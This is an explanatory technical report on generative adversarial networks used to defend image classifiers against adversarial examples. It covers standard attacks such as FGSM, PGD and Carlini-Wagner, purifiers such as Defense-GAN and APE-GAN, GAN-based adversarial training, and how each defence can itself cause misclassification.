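# GANs as defences against adversarial attacks, and how they can cause misclassification

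## What is an adversarial attack, and where can a GAN enter the defence?

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained against each other, in which one generates data and the other tries to distinguish it from real data. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method as a way to generate realistic images and other data. The word "adversarial" has a different meaning in "adversarial attack", where a person slightly changes an input so that a classifier mislabels it. Researchers have since used GANs to defend against such attacks by cleaning the classifier's inputs, training the classifier to resist them or flagging suspicious inputs. Adding a GAN also adds a component that can fail, and it can cause the classifier to mislabel an input it would otherwise have labelled correctly.

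### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

A classifier assigns one of a fixed set of labels to each input. For an image classifier, the input is a list of pixel brightness values, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the classifier as a function that turns this list into one probability per label, with the probabilities adding up to 1. The classifier assigns the label with the highest probability.

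An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model's answer wrong. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) moved the pixel values in a photograph of a panda up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The image classifier GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The radiology review *Convolutional neural networks* reprints both pictures and notes that a person sees no difference between them.

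The figure of 0.007 is the perturbation budget: the largest change that the attacker may make, measured by a stated distance. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, put the definition formally. Given a natural input $x$, a distance $\mathcal{D}$ and a small budget $\epsilon$, an altered input $x'$ is a valid adversarial example if $\mathcal{D}(x, x') \leq \epsilon$ and the classifier mislabels $x'$. Three distances are common:

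- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. The panda attack uses it, and it places no limit on how many pixels change.
- $L_2$ is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers.
- $L_0$ is the number of pixels that differ, however large each difference is.

A budget is hard to interpret unless we know which distance measure and dataset it refers to. On MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.25, and one of their networks mislabelled 89.4% of the attacked digits. This change is far larger than the one made to the panda image, but people can still read the digits because the images are almost pure black and white.

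Real attackers need not keep within any such budget. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images. Researchers still use the small-change setting because it gives a precise test. Carlini and colleagues concede that it is "highly limited", but think a system that fails in it will almost certainly also fail under more realistic conditions.

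Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attribute the large effect of changes too small to see to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks. Suppose a single unit multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who shifts every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the total by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. With 100,000 inputs and an average weight of 0.01, shifting each input by only 0.007 raises the total by 7. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Because the damage comes from the alignment of many tiny changes, defenders hope that a filter might remove them without harming the picture.

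### Three attacks that recur

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which produced the gibbon, takes one step. It computes the gradient of the classifier's loss (its training error) with respect to the input, which shows for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it makes the answer worse, and then moves every pixel by the full budget in the worse direction:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y)),$$

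where $J$ is the loss and $y$ the correct label.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and pulls the image back inside the budget after each one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used experiments to argue that PGD is close to the strongest attack possible using gradients alone. They made PGD the core of adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from adversarial examples made against it during training.

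The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that alters the label. It minimises

$$\|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x + \delta),$$

where $\delta$ is the change, $\|\delta\|_p$ its size under the chosen distance, and $f$ a function that falls to zero or below once the classifier gives the label the attacker wants. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two aims, and the attacker searches for the smallest value that still works.

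These attacks differ considerably in strength. FGSM was designed to be fast, and Carlini and colleagues advise against ever using it as the only test, because many defences block it almost completely but stop few other attacks.

### What the attacker knows

A robustness figure also depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the weights of its networks. A black-box attacker has no access to the internals and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Black-box attacks can still be practical. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute classifier, use full knowledge of it to create adversarial examples, and try them on the real target, because adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another.

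An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence. NIST classes it as a white-box attack, but an attacker with white-box access to every weight of a defended system can still run a standard attack without adapting it. The failure of such an attack provides little evidence that the defence is robust. According to Carlini and colleagues, people developed and tuned the standard attacks against earlier defences, so those attacks may well fail against a new one by accident. A common cause is gradient masking, where the defence makes the gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples.

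Defensive distillation, an early defence that retrains a classifier on its own softened outputs, cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the same kind of network with a new method and succeeded on every image.

Security engineers have long assumed that the attacker knows a system's design and lacks only the keys, and Carlini and colleagues apply the same rule to defences against adversarial attacks. A defence may draw fresh random numbers for each input, which the attacker cannot know in advance, but it must assume the attacker knows there is a GAN in front of the classifier.

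### How a GAN learns, and what it can produce

The network that produces data is the generator, $G$. It takes a latent code $z$, a short vector of numbers, and turns it into an output $G(z)$, for instance an image. The other network, the discriminator $D$, takes an image and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image came from the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the two to counterfeiters and police, each side improving because the other does. Their objective is $\min_G \max_D V$, where

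$$V = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over random draws of whatever its subscript names. The codes $z$ usually come from a Gaussian, or bell curve, and the images $x$ come from the distribution of real data, written $p_{\text{data}}$. $V$ is high when the discriminator outputs values near 1 for real images and near 0 for generated ones. Training therefore adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise $V$ and the generator's weights to lower it.

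The training program alternates between the two networks. It draws a batch of codes and a batch of real images and adjusts the discriminator slightly to raise the objective, then draws fresh codes and adjusts the generator slightly to lower it. Early on, the generated images are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, which leaves the generator almost no gradient, so Goodfellow and colleagues recommend training the generator to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead. A later variant, the Wasserstein GAN, drops the logarithms and compares the discriminator's average score on real images with its average score on generated ones. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) uses this variant because it trains more stably.

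In theory the contest has a clean ending. Write $p_g$ for the distribution of generated images. For a fixed generator the best discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)},$$

and the generator does best exactly when $p_g = p_{\text{data}}$. At that point the discriminator returns one half for every image and can do no better than a coin toss. But the proof that training arrives there assumes networks of unlimited capacity and updates made directly to the distributions. Real training updates the weights of finite networks, and the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs states outright that the convergence results do not apply in that case. A recent survey, *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives the same verdict.

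So a trained generator may not cover all of its data. One failure is mode dropping, in which the generator never produces some kinds of data in its training set. In the original GAN paper, Goodfellow and colleagues warned of a related failure, in which the generator maps too many different codes to the same image.

The generator's most important property for defence is its range, the set of all outputs it can produce. Suppose the latent code has 100 numbers and the image is a digit of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. The range is then a thin, curved sheet of at most 100 dimensions inside a 784-dimensional space. Almost all possible images lie off the sheet, including nearly all real digits, but the hope is that real digits lie close to it.

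### The closeness assumption

Most GAN defences assume that real data lie near the generator's range and that attacked data lie further away. If so, a defender can remove the attack by replacing a suspicious image with its nearest neighbour in that range, or can treat a large distance from the range as a warning sign. The defender cannot easily check how probable the image is instead, because a GAN has no explicit formula for that probability.

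For real data, Samangouei and colleagues cite a theorem that the average distance from an image to the generator's range shrinks to zero if the networks have enough capacity and training brings $p_g$ to $p_{\text{data}}$. These are the idealised conditions from the previous section. For attacked data, they offer only a hypothesis that adversarial noise follows a different distribution from the training images, so the replacement will remove it.

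An attack can increase an image's distance from the generator's range by at most the size of the change it makes. On a 784-pixel digit, a budget of 0.25 per pixel lets the attacker move the image by up to 7 in straight-line distance ($0.25 \times \sqrt{784}$), while a budget of 0.007 allows about 0.2. If the generator's error on ordinary images is already larger than that, distance can no longer separate clean inputs from attacked ones. The assumption is therefore most plausible for large budgets and simple images, which a generator can reproduce closely. It also doesn't guarantee the correct label, because the nearest point in the range may be a picture of something else.

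### Three places for a GAN

A GAN can clean a classifier's inputs through purification, which means rewriting an input with a generative model before classification to remove an attack. Defense-GAN searches for the latent code whose output best matches the input, then passes that output to the classifier. All inputs go through the generator, attacked or not, so the generator's mistakes can affect any of them.

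Developers can instead use a GAN during training, either to generate extra training data or to produce attacks for the classifier to learn from. They can then discard the GAN, because it doesn't process inputs once the classifier is deployed. However, the GAN's errors may still affect what the classifier learned.

A GAN can also serve as a detector, flagging suspicious inputs by the discriminator's score or by their distance from the generator's range. Accepted images reach the classifier unchanged. The typical mistake is to reject a legitimate input, and Carlini and colleagues ask that papers on such defences report how clean accuracy falls as the rejection threshold changes.

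### Counting the errors

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that a system labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a stated attack and perturbation budget. Unlike clean accuracy, which is measured directly, robust accuracy is only an upper limit, because a better attack may lower it.

Neither figure reveals how often the defence itself does harm. A defence-induced error is an input that the bare classifier labels correctly and the defended classifier labels wrongly. (Where the GAN was used only in training, the bare classifier is the same model trained without it.) To find such errors one has to run both systems on the same inputs and sort the results. The counts below are invented, for 1,000 unattacked images:

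| | Defended classifier right | Defended classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Bare classifier right** | 910 | 40 |
| **Bare classifier wrong** | 30 | 20 |

The bare classifier gets 950 images right and the defended one 940. The defence introduced 40 new errors and corrected 30 of the bare classifier's 50. A paper that reports only averages would show clean accuracy falling from 95% to 94%. Those averages would be the same if the defence had introduced 10 errors and corrected none, or introduced 60 and corrected all 50.

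The difference matters most when the broken images have something in common. If all 40 belong to one class with 100 test images, the defence has broken 40% of that class, even though the average has changed by only one point. Whether that is tolerable depends on the use. Carlini and colleagues point out that any loss of clean accuracy may be too much where attacks are unlikely and would do little harm.

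The same table works under attack, as long as the attacker can attack each system separately. An image then counts as correctly classified only if every attack tried within the budget fails. The upper right cell now also includes images that an attacker can get misclassified only because the GAN is there. Averages can be misleading here too, because two attacks that each succeed on half the images may together succeed on all of them. Carlini and colleagues therefore want attacks compared image by image.

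## How does a GAN clean an input before it is classified?

Defense-GAN cleans an image by searching for a latent code from which its generator produces a similar image, which then replaces the original. Other purifiers use a generator that takes the suspicious image as input and returns a repaired version in a single pass. This can be a thousand times faster, but the generator has to be trained on examples of attacks.

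### Defense-GAN step by step

Samangouei and colleagues train a Wasserstein GAN on ordinary images, without labels and without any attacked examples. After training, the discriminator has no further role and the generator's weights stay fixed. To classify an input $x$, the program then works as follows:

1. It draws $R$ random latent codes.
2. From each code it takes $L$ steps of gradient descent on the squared distance between the generator's output and the input, $\|G(z) - x\|_2^2$. Each step changes only the code.
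3. It keeps the code $z^*$ whose output came closest to $x$.
4. It gives $G(z^*)$ to the classifier and discards $x$.

Suppose the input is a handwritten 7 with grey speckle across the background. The generator learned from clean digits and should have no code that produces speckle, so the closest image it can make should be a clean 7.

*On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond* (Chen, Xie and Zhu, 2020) describes Defense-GAN's search for an image's representation as inverting the generator. An ordinary classifier computes its internal representation directly from the image, but Defense-GAN has to find its representation, called a code, by trial and correction because the generator only turns codes into images.

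The search can get stuck at a code that produces a poor 9 because all the nearby codes are worse, even though a code elsewhere produces a good 7. The number of starts therefore matters a lot. When Samangouei and colleagues attacked MNIST digits with black-box FGSM and searched for 100 steps, accuracy was 53.3% with one start and 94.6% with twenty.

More steps help only up to a point. With ten starts, accuracy on the attacked digits rose from about 80% at 25 steps to 93.3% at 400, then fell to 90.8% at 1,600, because a long search begins to reproduce some of the attacker's noise as well. The best stopping point therefore depends on the attack, and the authors concede that $L$ and $R$ may be hard to tune without knowing it. (Both settings also have a large effect on clean accuracy.)

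### The argument from a perfect GAN

In the ideal case described earlier, the generator can produce a near-copy of every ordinary image, so the classifier would receive practically the original. Samangouei and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently expressive GAN should cause no significant drop in accuracy, and that the classifier should not need retraining.

This assumes more than a large network and successful training. The underlying theorem is about the generator output closest to the image, but a search of 200 steps may stop at a different one. The theorem is also about the average distance, which can be small even when a few unusual images are far from anything the generator can produce. Even a small reconstruction error might change the label, as a small attack does.

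The experiments can test this argument. If reconstructions are nearly identical to originals, a classifier trained on originals should classify reconstructions as well as one trained on reconstructions. On MNIST under black-box attack, the two classifiers scored within one percentage point of each other. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, they differed by up to eight points, so the reconstructions there must have differed from the originals in ways that affected classification.

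### What Defense-GAN scored

Samangouei and colleagues tested four small classifiers, A to D, on the 10,000 test images of each dataset, with 200 steps and ten starts. Their FGSM attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3, a large change on a scale from 0 to 1.

The black-box attacker began with 150 images, added synthetic ones labelled by querying the target, and trained a substitute classifier on them all. The white-box attacker knew everything, including the random codes from which the search would start, and also used a randomised version of FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack. An appendix adds white-box tests on CelebA, which has more than 200,000 face photographs, here cropped and shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. In these tests, the classifier predicted gender and the search used only two starts.

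These are the figures for classifier A, trained on reconstructions, under FGSM. The ranges cover two different substitute classifiers.

| Dataset | No attack, no defence | White-box, no defence | White-box, Defense-GAN | Black-box, Defense-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.7% | 21.7% | 98.8% | 91.4–93.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.4% | 10.2% | 87.9% | 47.9–58.6% |
| CelebA | 96.5% | 8.7% | 92.6% | not reported |

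Accuracy on MNIST stayed between 91.6% and 98.9% across all four classifiers and all three white-box attacks. On CelebA, the Carlini-Wagner attack did more damage, reducing accuracy to between 74.7% and 82.1%. Under black-box attacks on Fashion-MNIST, accuracy ranged from 37.2% to 60.8% across all classifiers and both ways of training them. The paper attributes these low scores to the perturbation budget of 0.3, at which even a person has trouble recognising the clothes. Another classifier scored 88.4% at a budget of 0.1.

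The white-box and black-box columns are swapped. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so accuracy should be no higher under white-box attacks than under black-box attacks. Here it is higher on both datasets, by roughly 30 to 40 points on Fashion-MNIST.

The most likely explanation is that the white-box attacks never obtained a useful gradient. To calculate how one pixel affects the final label, an attacker has to trace its influence through all 200 steps of the search. This difficulty looks like gradient masking, although Samangouei and colleagues count it among the strengths of their method. The 98.8% is therefore weak evidence of robustness, and Chen and colleagues later built an attack that gets around the difficulty.

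The black-box comparison with adversarial training is also less favourable to Defense-GAN than the paper's summary suggests. Adversarial training on FGSM examples with the matching budget beat Defense-GAN in four of the eight MNIST pairings of classifier and substitute, and in six of the eight on Fashion-MNIST. It had the advantage of training on the same kind of attack it later faced. But it did very badly with some classifiers, and its accuracy fell to 11.2% in one MNIST pairing where Defense-GAN kept about 88%.

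Cleaning one MNIST or Fashion-MNIST image with 200 steps and ten starts took 0.675 seconds on a single graphics card. Ten starts took about a quarter longer than one, because they can run in parallel. The steps must run one after another, so doubling them doubles the time. At 0.675 seconds each, cleaning the 10,000 test images one by one would take nearly two hours. The paper describes such times as acceptable for most applications.

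### Adding the discriminator to the search

Defense-GAN makes no use of the discriminator once training ends, although its weights hold information about which images look real. Santhanam and Grnarova (2018), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging an Entire GAN*, brought it into the search. Their method, Cowboy, looks for the code that minimises

$$\frac{\|G(z) - x\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log \frac{1}{D(G(z))}.$$

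The first term is a rescaled version of Defense-GAN's distance. The second grows when the discriminator gives the output a low probability of being real. A larger $\sigma$ lets the output move further from the input if that makes it look more realistic. Santhanam and Grnarova derive the formula by treating "close to the input" and "looks real" as independent events and maximising the probability of both.

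They compared the two methods on four datasets under five attacks, with 5,000 search steps each. Cowboy won 18 of the 20 comparisons and tied the other two, and its largest gain was 13 points. The discriminator seems to help when everything else is equal.

In absolute terms, though, the results were uneven. On MNIST, Cowboy raised accuracy from 2% to 81% under PGD, but only from 2% to 15% under the basic iterative method (BIM). The gap is surprising because BIM, like PGD, repeats small FGSM steps within a fixed limit on the perturbation. On Fashion-MNIST, cleaning lowered accuracy from 50% to 34% under the virtual adversary method, which looks for the direction in which the classifier's output is most sensitive.

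The GAN may be part of the problem. Santhanam and Grnarova trained it for only 2,000 steps on these two datasets, without tuning. Their own run of Defense-GAN scored just 74% on MNIST under FGSM.

The cleaning is meant for images that the discriminator has already flagged as suspicious. The results table gives the accuracy on unattacked images without cleaning, and on attacked images before and after cleaning. It doesn't give the accuracy on unattacked images cleaned by mistake, so it doesn't measure errors caused by the defence itself.

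### Cleaning in a single pass

Shen, Jin and colleagues (2017), in *APE-GAN*, did away with the latent code altogether. Their generator takes an image, shrinks it through a few layers and expands it back to full size. It learns from pairs consisting of a clean image and the same image after an FGSM attack, and its training loss is

$$l = 0.7\, l_{\text{mse}} + 0.3\, l_{\text{adv}}.$$

Here $l_{\text{mse}}$ is the average squared pixel difference between the repaired image and the clean original, and $l_{\text{adv}}$ falls as the discriminator becomes more likely to classify the repaired image as clean. The discriminator tends to learn faster than the generator, so Shen and colleagues updated the generator twice for each discriminator update.

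On MNIST, APE-GAN cut the share of FGSM images that the classifier mislabelled from 96.3% to 2.8%. The share fell from 77.8% to 26.4% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and from 72.9% to 40.1% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The error rate on ordinary images rose slightly, from 0.8% to 1.2% on MNIST, from 9.9% to 10.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 22.9% to 24.0% on ImageNet. These averages do not show how many errors the defence caused.

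The purifier's performance depends on its training examples. Shen and colleagues trained the MNIST purifier on attacks with a budget of 0.3. When they raised the budget to 0.4, the error rate rose from 2.8% to 21.0%. The purifier was also less effective against attacks that change a few pixels by a large amount, which look very different from FGSM. Two attacks of this type, the $L_0$ version of Carlini-Wagner and JSMA, still fooled the classifier on 27.0% and 38.6% of digits. The other five attacks each fooled it on at most 2.8%.

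Shen and colleagues call their attacks white-box because the attacker knew the classifier completely, but the attacker did not account for the purifier. This report classes them as standard attacks on the bare classifier. They test whether APE-GAN can repair images made by an attacker who ignores it.

### Search or single pass?

Defense-GAN and single-pass purifiers differ most obviously in speed. In *Leveraging Generalizability of Image-to-Image Translation for Enhanced Adversarial Defense*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) timed Defense-GAN against their own single-pass purifier. Defense-GAN took 2,450 milliseconds to clean an MNIST image and 3,750 to clean a CIFAR-10 image, while their purifier took 2.1 and 3.5. Only the single-pass purifier is fast enough for a camera that delivers 30 frames a second.

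The search takes time, but it makes the defence independent of particular attacks. The defender needs no attacked images for training. Whatever the attacker did to the input, the classifier receives an image produced by the generator, so noise can get through only if the generator can produce it.

The same restriction removes any real detail that the generator cannot draw, which matters little for digits but a great deal for photographs. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Defense-GAN scored 96.6% on MNIST under FGSM but only 9.6% on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing among ten classes. Santhanam and Grnarova had obtained 42% with Defense-GAN on CIFAR-10 under FGSM, compared with 30% for their undefended classifier. The gap between the two CIFAR-10 results suggests that much depends on how well the GAN is trained and the search is set up. Even 42% is poor for a classifier that labels 78% of unattacked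 images correctly.

A single-pass generator starts from the image itself and can preserve its detail, which is probably why this design works on ImageNet. But nothing confines its output to realistic images, and it has to learn what an attack looks like. To test how well this learning transfers to other attacks, Zhang and colleagues trained a purifier only on PGD attacks against InceptionV3, an ImageNet classifier. It restored accuracy to 71.1% under PGD and 73.8% under DeepFool, an attack that moves the image step by step towards the nearest decision boundary. Under AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks, it restored accuracy to only 27.8%, while a purifier trained on AutoAttack images reached 70.8%. A single-pass purifier can therefore handle some attacks that were not in its training data, but the defender cannot assume that it will handle others.

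The two designs also differ in how hard they are to attack. A single-pass generator and the classifier behind it form one network, so an attacker who knows both can calculate a gradient through them with standard tools. Calculating a gradient through Defense-GAN's search takes a lot of computation, and an attacker who instead probes the system with trial images has to wait for a complete search each time. These obstacles make an attack harder but don't rule one out.

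### Purifiers from 2025 and 2026

*NADD* (2026) describes diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many steps, as the current state of the art for purification. Researchers still publish GAN purifiers, and most of the recent ones use a single pass.

Zhang and colleagues' purifier builds on pix2pix, a GAN that converts one kind of picture into another, such as satellite photographs into maps. The discriminator scores small patches separately rather than the whole image at once, so its feedback to the generator indicates where a repair looks wrong. The training loss compares the repaired image with the clean one, both pixel by pixel and by the features a pretrained classifier extracts from them.

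Zhang and colleagues tested this purifier with FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet they added BIM, AutoAttack, DeepFool and a version of FGSM with momentum, which carries over part of the direction of earlier steps. The training data included all of these attacks except DeepFool. For InceptionV3, cleaning raised accuracy from 0.5% to 70.4% under AutoAttack and from 0.4% to 72.3% under DeepFool, while accuracy on unattacked images fell from 76.8% to 76.1%. For another classifier, ResNet50V2, accuracy on unattacked images fell further, from 67.0% to 62.4%.

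One of their results is suspiciously high. The bare CIFAR-10 classifier labels 89.6% of unattacked images correctly, so perfectly restoring the attacked images would give the same score, yet it scored 94.6% on images that had been attacked with FGSM and then purified. A possible explanation is that FGSM uses the correct label to calculate its change to the image, so the change contains information about that label, which a generator trained on 150,000 attacked images can learn to use. If so, part of the score depends on information that a different attack may not add to the image.

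Some of the attacks may also have been fragile. Zhang and colleagues noticed that saving attacked images to a file and loading them again clearly improved the classifier's accuracy, so they kept the images in memory throughout. Shen and colleagues had similarly reported that rounding the pixels to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file seriously degraded their adversarial examples. A purifier's success against an attack is less impressive when rounding alone undoes part of that attack.

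*HQMSGAN* (Stanly, Selvaraj and Paul, 2026) reports much smaller gains. It replaces the middle of a single-pass generator with a small quantum circuit, simulated on conventional hardware, and uses three discriminators that examine the image at different resolutions. The defence was tested on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST against FGSM, BIM, PGD and a momentum version of BIM. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, averaged over nine circuit designs, cleaning raised accuracy by between 1.7 points (FGSM) and 2.9 points (the momentum attack). But in a separate comparison at a budget of 0.2, cleaning reduced accuracy under BIM from 80.2% to 53.1%.

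The quantum circuit contributed little, since cleaning still added 1.3 to 2.7 percentage points of accuracy when Stanly and colleagues replaced the circuit with ordinary network layers. They report better results from larger circuits, but most of that advantage existed before cleaning. Under FGSM, cleaning added about two points with both the largest circuit (87.9% to 89.9%) and the smallest (82.6% to 84.7%).

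Their attacks also look weak. PGD with a budget of 0.3 left the undefended MNIST classifier with an average accuracy of 69%, while in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, PGD with the same budget reduced a different MNIST classifier's accuracy to 9.3%.

The attacks in both papers targeted the classifier alone, as in APE-GAN, so neither paper measures robust accuracy against an attacker who knows about the purifier. Stanly and colleagues also review AdvPurify-GAN, a 2026 purifier for medical images, and list vulnerability to such adaptive attacks as one of its main problems.

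## How are GANs used to train a classifier or to detect attacks?

The other two uses of a GAN, training and detection, cause errors differently from purification. Training with a GAN can put the classifier's decision boundary in the wrong place, while a detector can raise false alarms or miss attacks.

### Training against a generator's attacks

Adversarial training requires a new perturbation each time the model trains on an image. PGD takes many gradient calculations to produce each one, so several groups have tried to replace PGD with a generator that produces the perturbation in a single pass.

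Lee, Han and Lee (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Trainer*, built an early version. Their generator's input is a gradient $\Delta$, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's probability for the correct label. Its output is a perturbation $G(\Delta)$, which the training program adds to the image. The classifier takes the place of the discriminator, so no network checks whether images look real. The generator minimises

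$$L_G = F(x + G(\Delta))_y + c_g \|G(\Delta)\|_2^2,$$

where $F(\cdot)_y$ is the classifier's probability for the correct label $y$. The second term penalises large perturbations. The classifier minimises

$$L_F = \alpha J(x, y) + (1 - \alpha)\, J(x + G(\Delta), y),$$

where $J$ is its usual training loss. Lee and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5, which gives clean and attacked images equal weight, and updated the two networks in turn.

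This design has no fixed perturbation budget, so the size of the perturbations depends on the constant $c_g$. If it is too high, the generator produces no perturbation. If it is too low, the perturbations become very large, and the classifier may have to learn the original label for an image that no longer shows the original object.

With a well-chosen constant, Lee and colleagues' method improved accuracy on ordinary images, which is unusual for a defence. Over 50 runs on CIFAR-10, average clean accuracy rose from 77.5% to 80.3%, while adversarial training with FGSM reached 78.1%. The network was deliberately small, which left more room for improvement. The evidence of robustness is much weaker, because they tested only one-step gradient attacks. Training took three to four times as long as with the fast gradient method.

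Zhao, Mahmoud and Alwidian (2023), in *Evaluation of GAN-Based Model for Adversarial Training*, used stronger attacks. Their objective has the familiar GAN form, with the classifier $D$ again in the discriminator's place:

$$\min_D \max_G \sum_i L(D(x_i), y_i) + \sum_i L(D(x_i + \epsilon G(I)), y_i).$$

The last layer of the generator keeps each output between −1 and 1, so multiplying by $\epsilon$ guarantees that the perturbation stays within the budget. Zhao and colleagues trained two generators at once for variety and compared four choices for the generator's input $I$: the image, the image with random noise, the sign of the classifier's gradient, and the image with the gradient's sign.

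Classifiers were more robust when the generator received gradient information. A budget of 8/255, the usual notation for colour images, lets each pixel value change by up to eight steps out of 255. On CIFAR-10, generators without gradient information produced classifiers with robust accuracy above 40% at 4/255 but only 10% to 20% at 16/255. With the gradient's sign as input, accuracy under PGD was 57.4% at 4/255, 45.6% at 8/255 and 23.7% at 16/255. An undefended classifier scored about zero. Raising the number of PGD steps from 100 to 1,000 lowered accuracy at 8/255 only to 45.3%, so the result was probably not due to stopping the attack too early.

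Training on the generated attacks lowered accuracy on clean images by roughly 10 to 15 points. The defence causes these errors even though the generator is absent when the classifier is in use. The classifiers scored over 90% on clean training images but only 65% to 80% on clean test images. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the generated attacks shift the training data so far that the network cannot fit both the original and the shifted images.

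The generator's attacks were also weaker than PGD's. On one example image, the generator needed a smaller perturbation than FGSM to change the label, but a larger one than PGD. At 16/255, classifiers trained for 200 or 300 passes through the data resisted PGD less well than one trained for 100, though they resisted FGSM slightly better. Zhao and colleagues think the generator had settled on the one-step gradient direction and stopped finding new attacks. If so, the classifier became better at resisting the generator's attacks without becoming more robust in general.

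A version trained with $L_2$ perturbations kept over 60% accuracy under an $L_2$ PGD attack, compared with about 40% for a classifier trained on PGD, but it was not robust to the Carlini-Wagner attack. Testing a defence against only one attack can therefore be misleading.

These generators are attractive mainly because they are fast. Zhao and colleagues count at most five gradient calculations per training step, as many as adversarial training with a four-step attack needs. The generators therefore save time only over adversarial training with a longer attack.

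In *Robustness-via-Synthesis*, Baytaş and Deb (2021) reviewed earlier work of this kind and concluded it had not matched gradient-based adversarial training. They warn that a generator given a single image or its gradient may overfit to one subtle perturbation, which fits what Zhao and colleagues later observed. Baytaş and Deb's own generator takes only random numbers as input, and they report robustness comparable to existing methods.

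### Using only the discriminator

Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2019), in *GanDef*, kept PGD as the attacker and added a discriminator that reads the classifier's output scores. The discriminator guesses from these scores whether the image was attacked, and the classifier learns to label images correctly while making that guess difficult:

$$\min_C \max_D \; \mathbb{E}[J(x, y)] - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[-\log D(s \mid C(x))].$$

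Here $C(x)$ is the list of scores, $s$ indicates whether the image was attacked, and $D(s \mid C(x))$ is the probability that the discriminator gives to the true value of $s$. The constant $\gamma$ sets the weight of the contest with the discriminator, and when $\gamma = 0$ the method becomes ordinary adversarial training. If even the best discriminator can only guess, the scores contain no information about whether the image was attacked.

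The fairest comparison for GanDef is a classifier trained on the same mixture of clean and PGD images but without a discriminator. On CIFAR-10, that classifier scored 83.7% on clean images and 43.5% under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255, while GanDef scored 84.1% and 45.6%. The discriminator therefore added about two points of robust accuracy without lowering clean accuracy. Training on PGD images alone, a simpler change than adding the GAN, raised robust accuracy more, to 48.3%, with 82.1% on clean images.

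### Searching for pairs of latent codes

The methods so far attack images from the training set. *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) instead searches a generator's range for two latent codes whose images are close but receive different labels from the classifier. Jalal and colleagues developed this search partly to attack Defense-GAN, then used the pairs for training.

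The classifier's weights $\theta$ minimise

$$\mu \max_{z, z'} \mathcal{L}\big(C_\theta(G(z)), C_\theta(G(z'))\big) + (1-\mu)\, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(y_i, C_\theta(x_i)\big),$$

where the search may use only pairs with $\|G(z) - G(z')\|_2 \leq 2\eta + 2\epsilon$. The first term measures how strongly the classifier's answers to the two images disagree, and the second is the ordinary loss on $N$ real images. The weight $\mu$ balances them, $\epsilon$ is the attacker's budget, and $\eta$ is the distance within which every real image should have a generated neighbour.

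The limit on the distance between the two generated images comes from adding the distances along a path between them. A real image $x$ has a generated neighbour at most $\eta$ away. An attacked copy $x'$ is at most $\epsilon$ from $x$, so its nearest generated image is at most $\eta + \epsilon$ away. The path from one generated image to the other through $x$ and $x'$ is therefore at most $2\eta + 2\epsilon$ long. Jalal and colleagues conclude that protecting the classifier against such generated pairs also protects it against attacks on real images. The path shows only that the images are close, but the conclusion also requires the classifier to give a real image the same label as its generated neighbour. The earlier results on Fashion-MNIST suggest that classifiers do not always do so.

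Codes are easier to search than images because they have far fewer numbers. The search can also find pairs that don't resemble any training image. This addresses a problem that Jalal and colleagues saw in standard adversarial training on MNIST, where a classifier could reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images while its accuracy on test images stayed near 90%.

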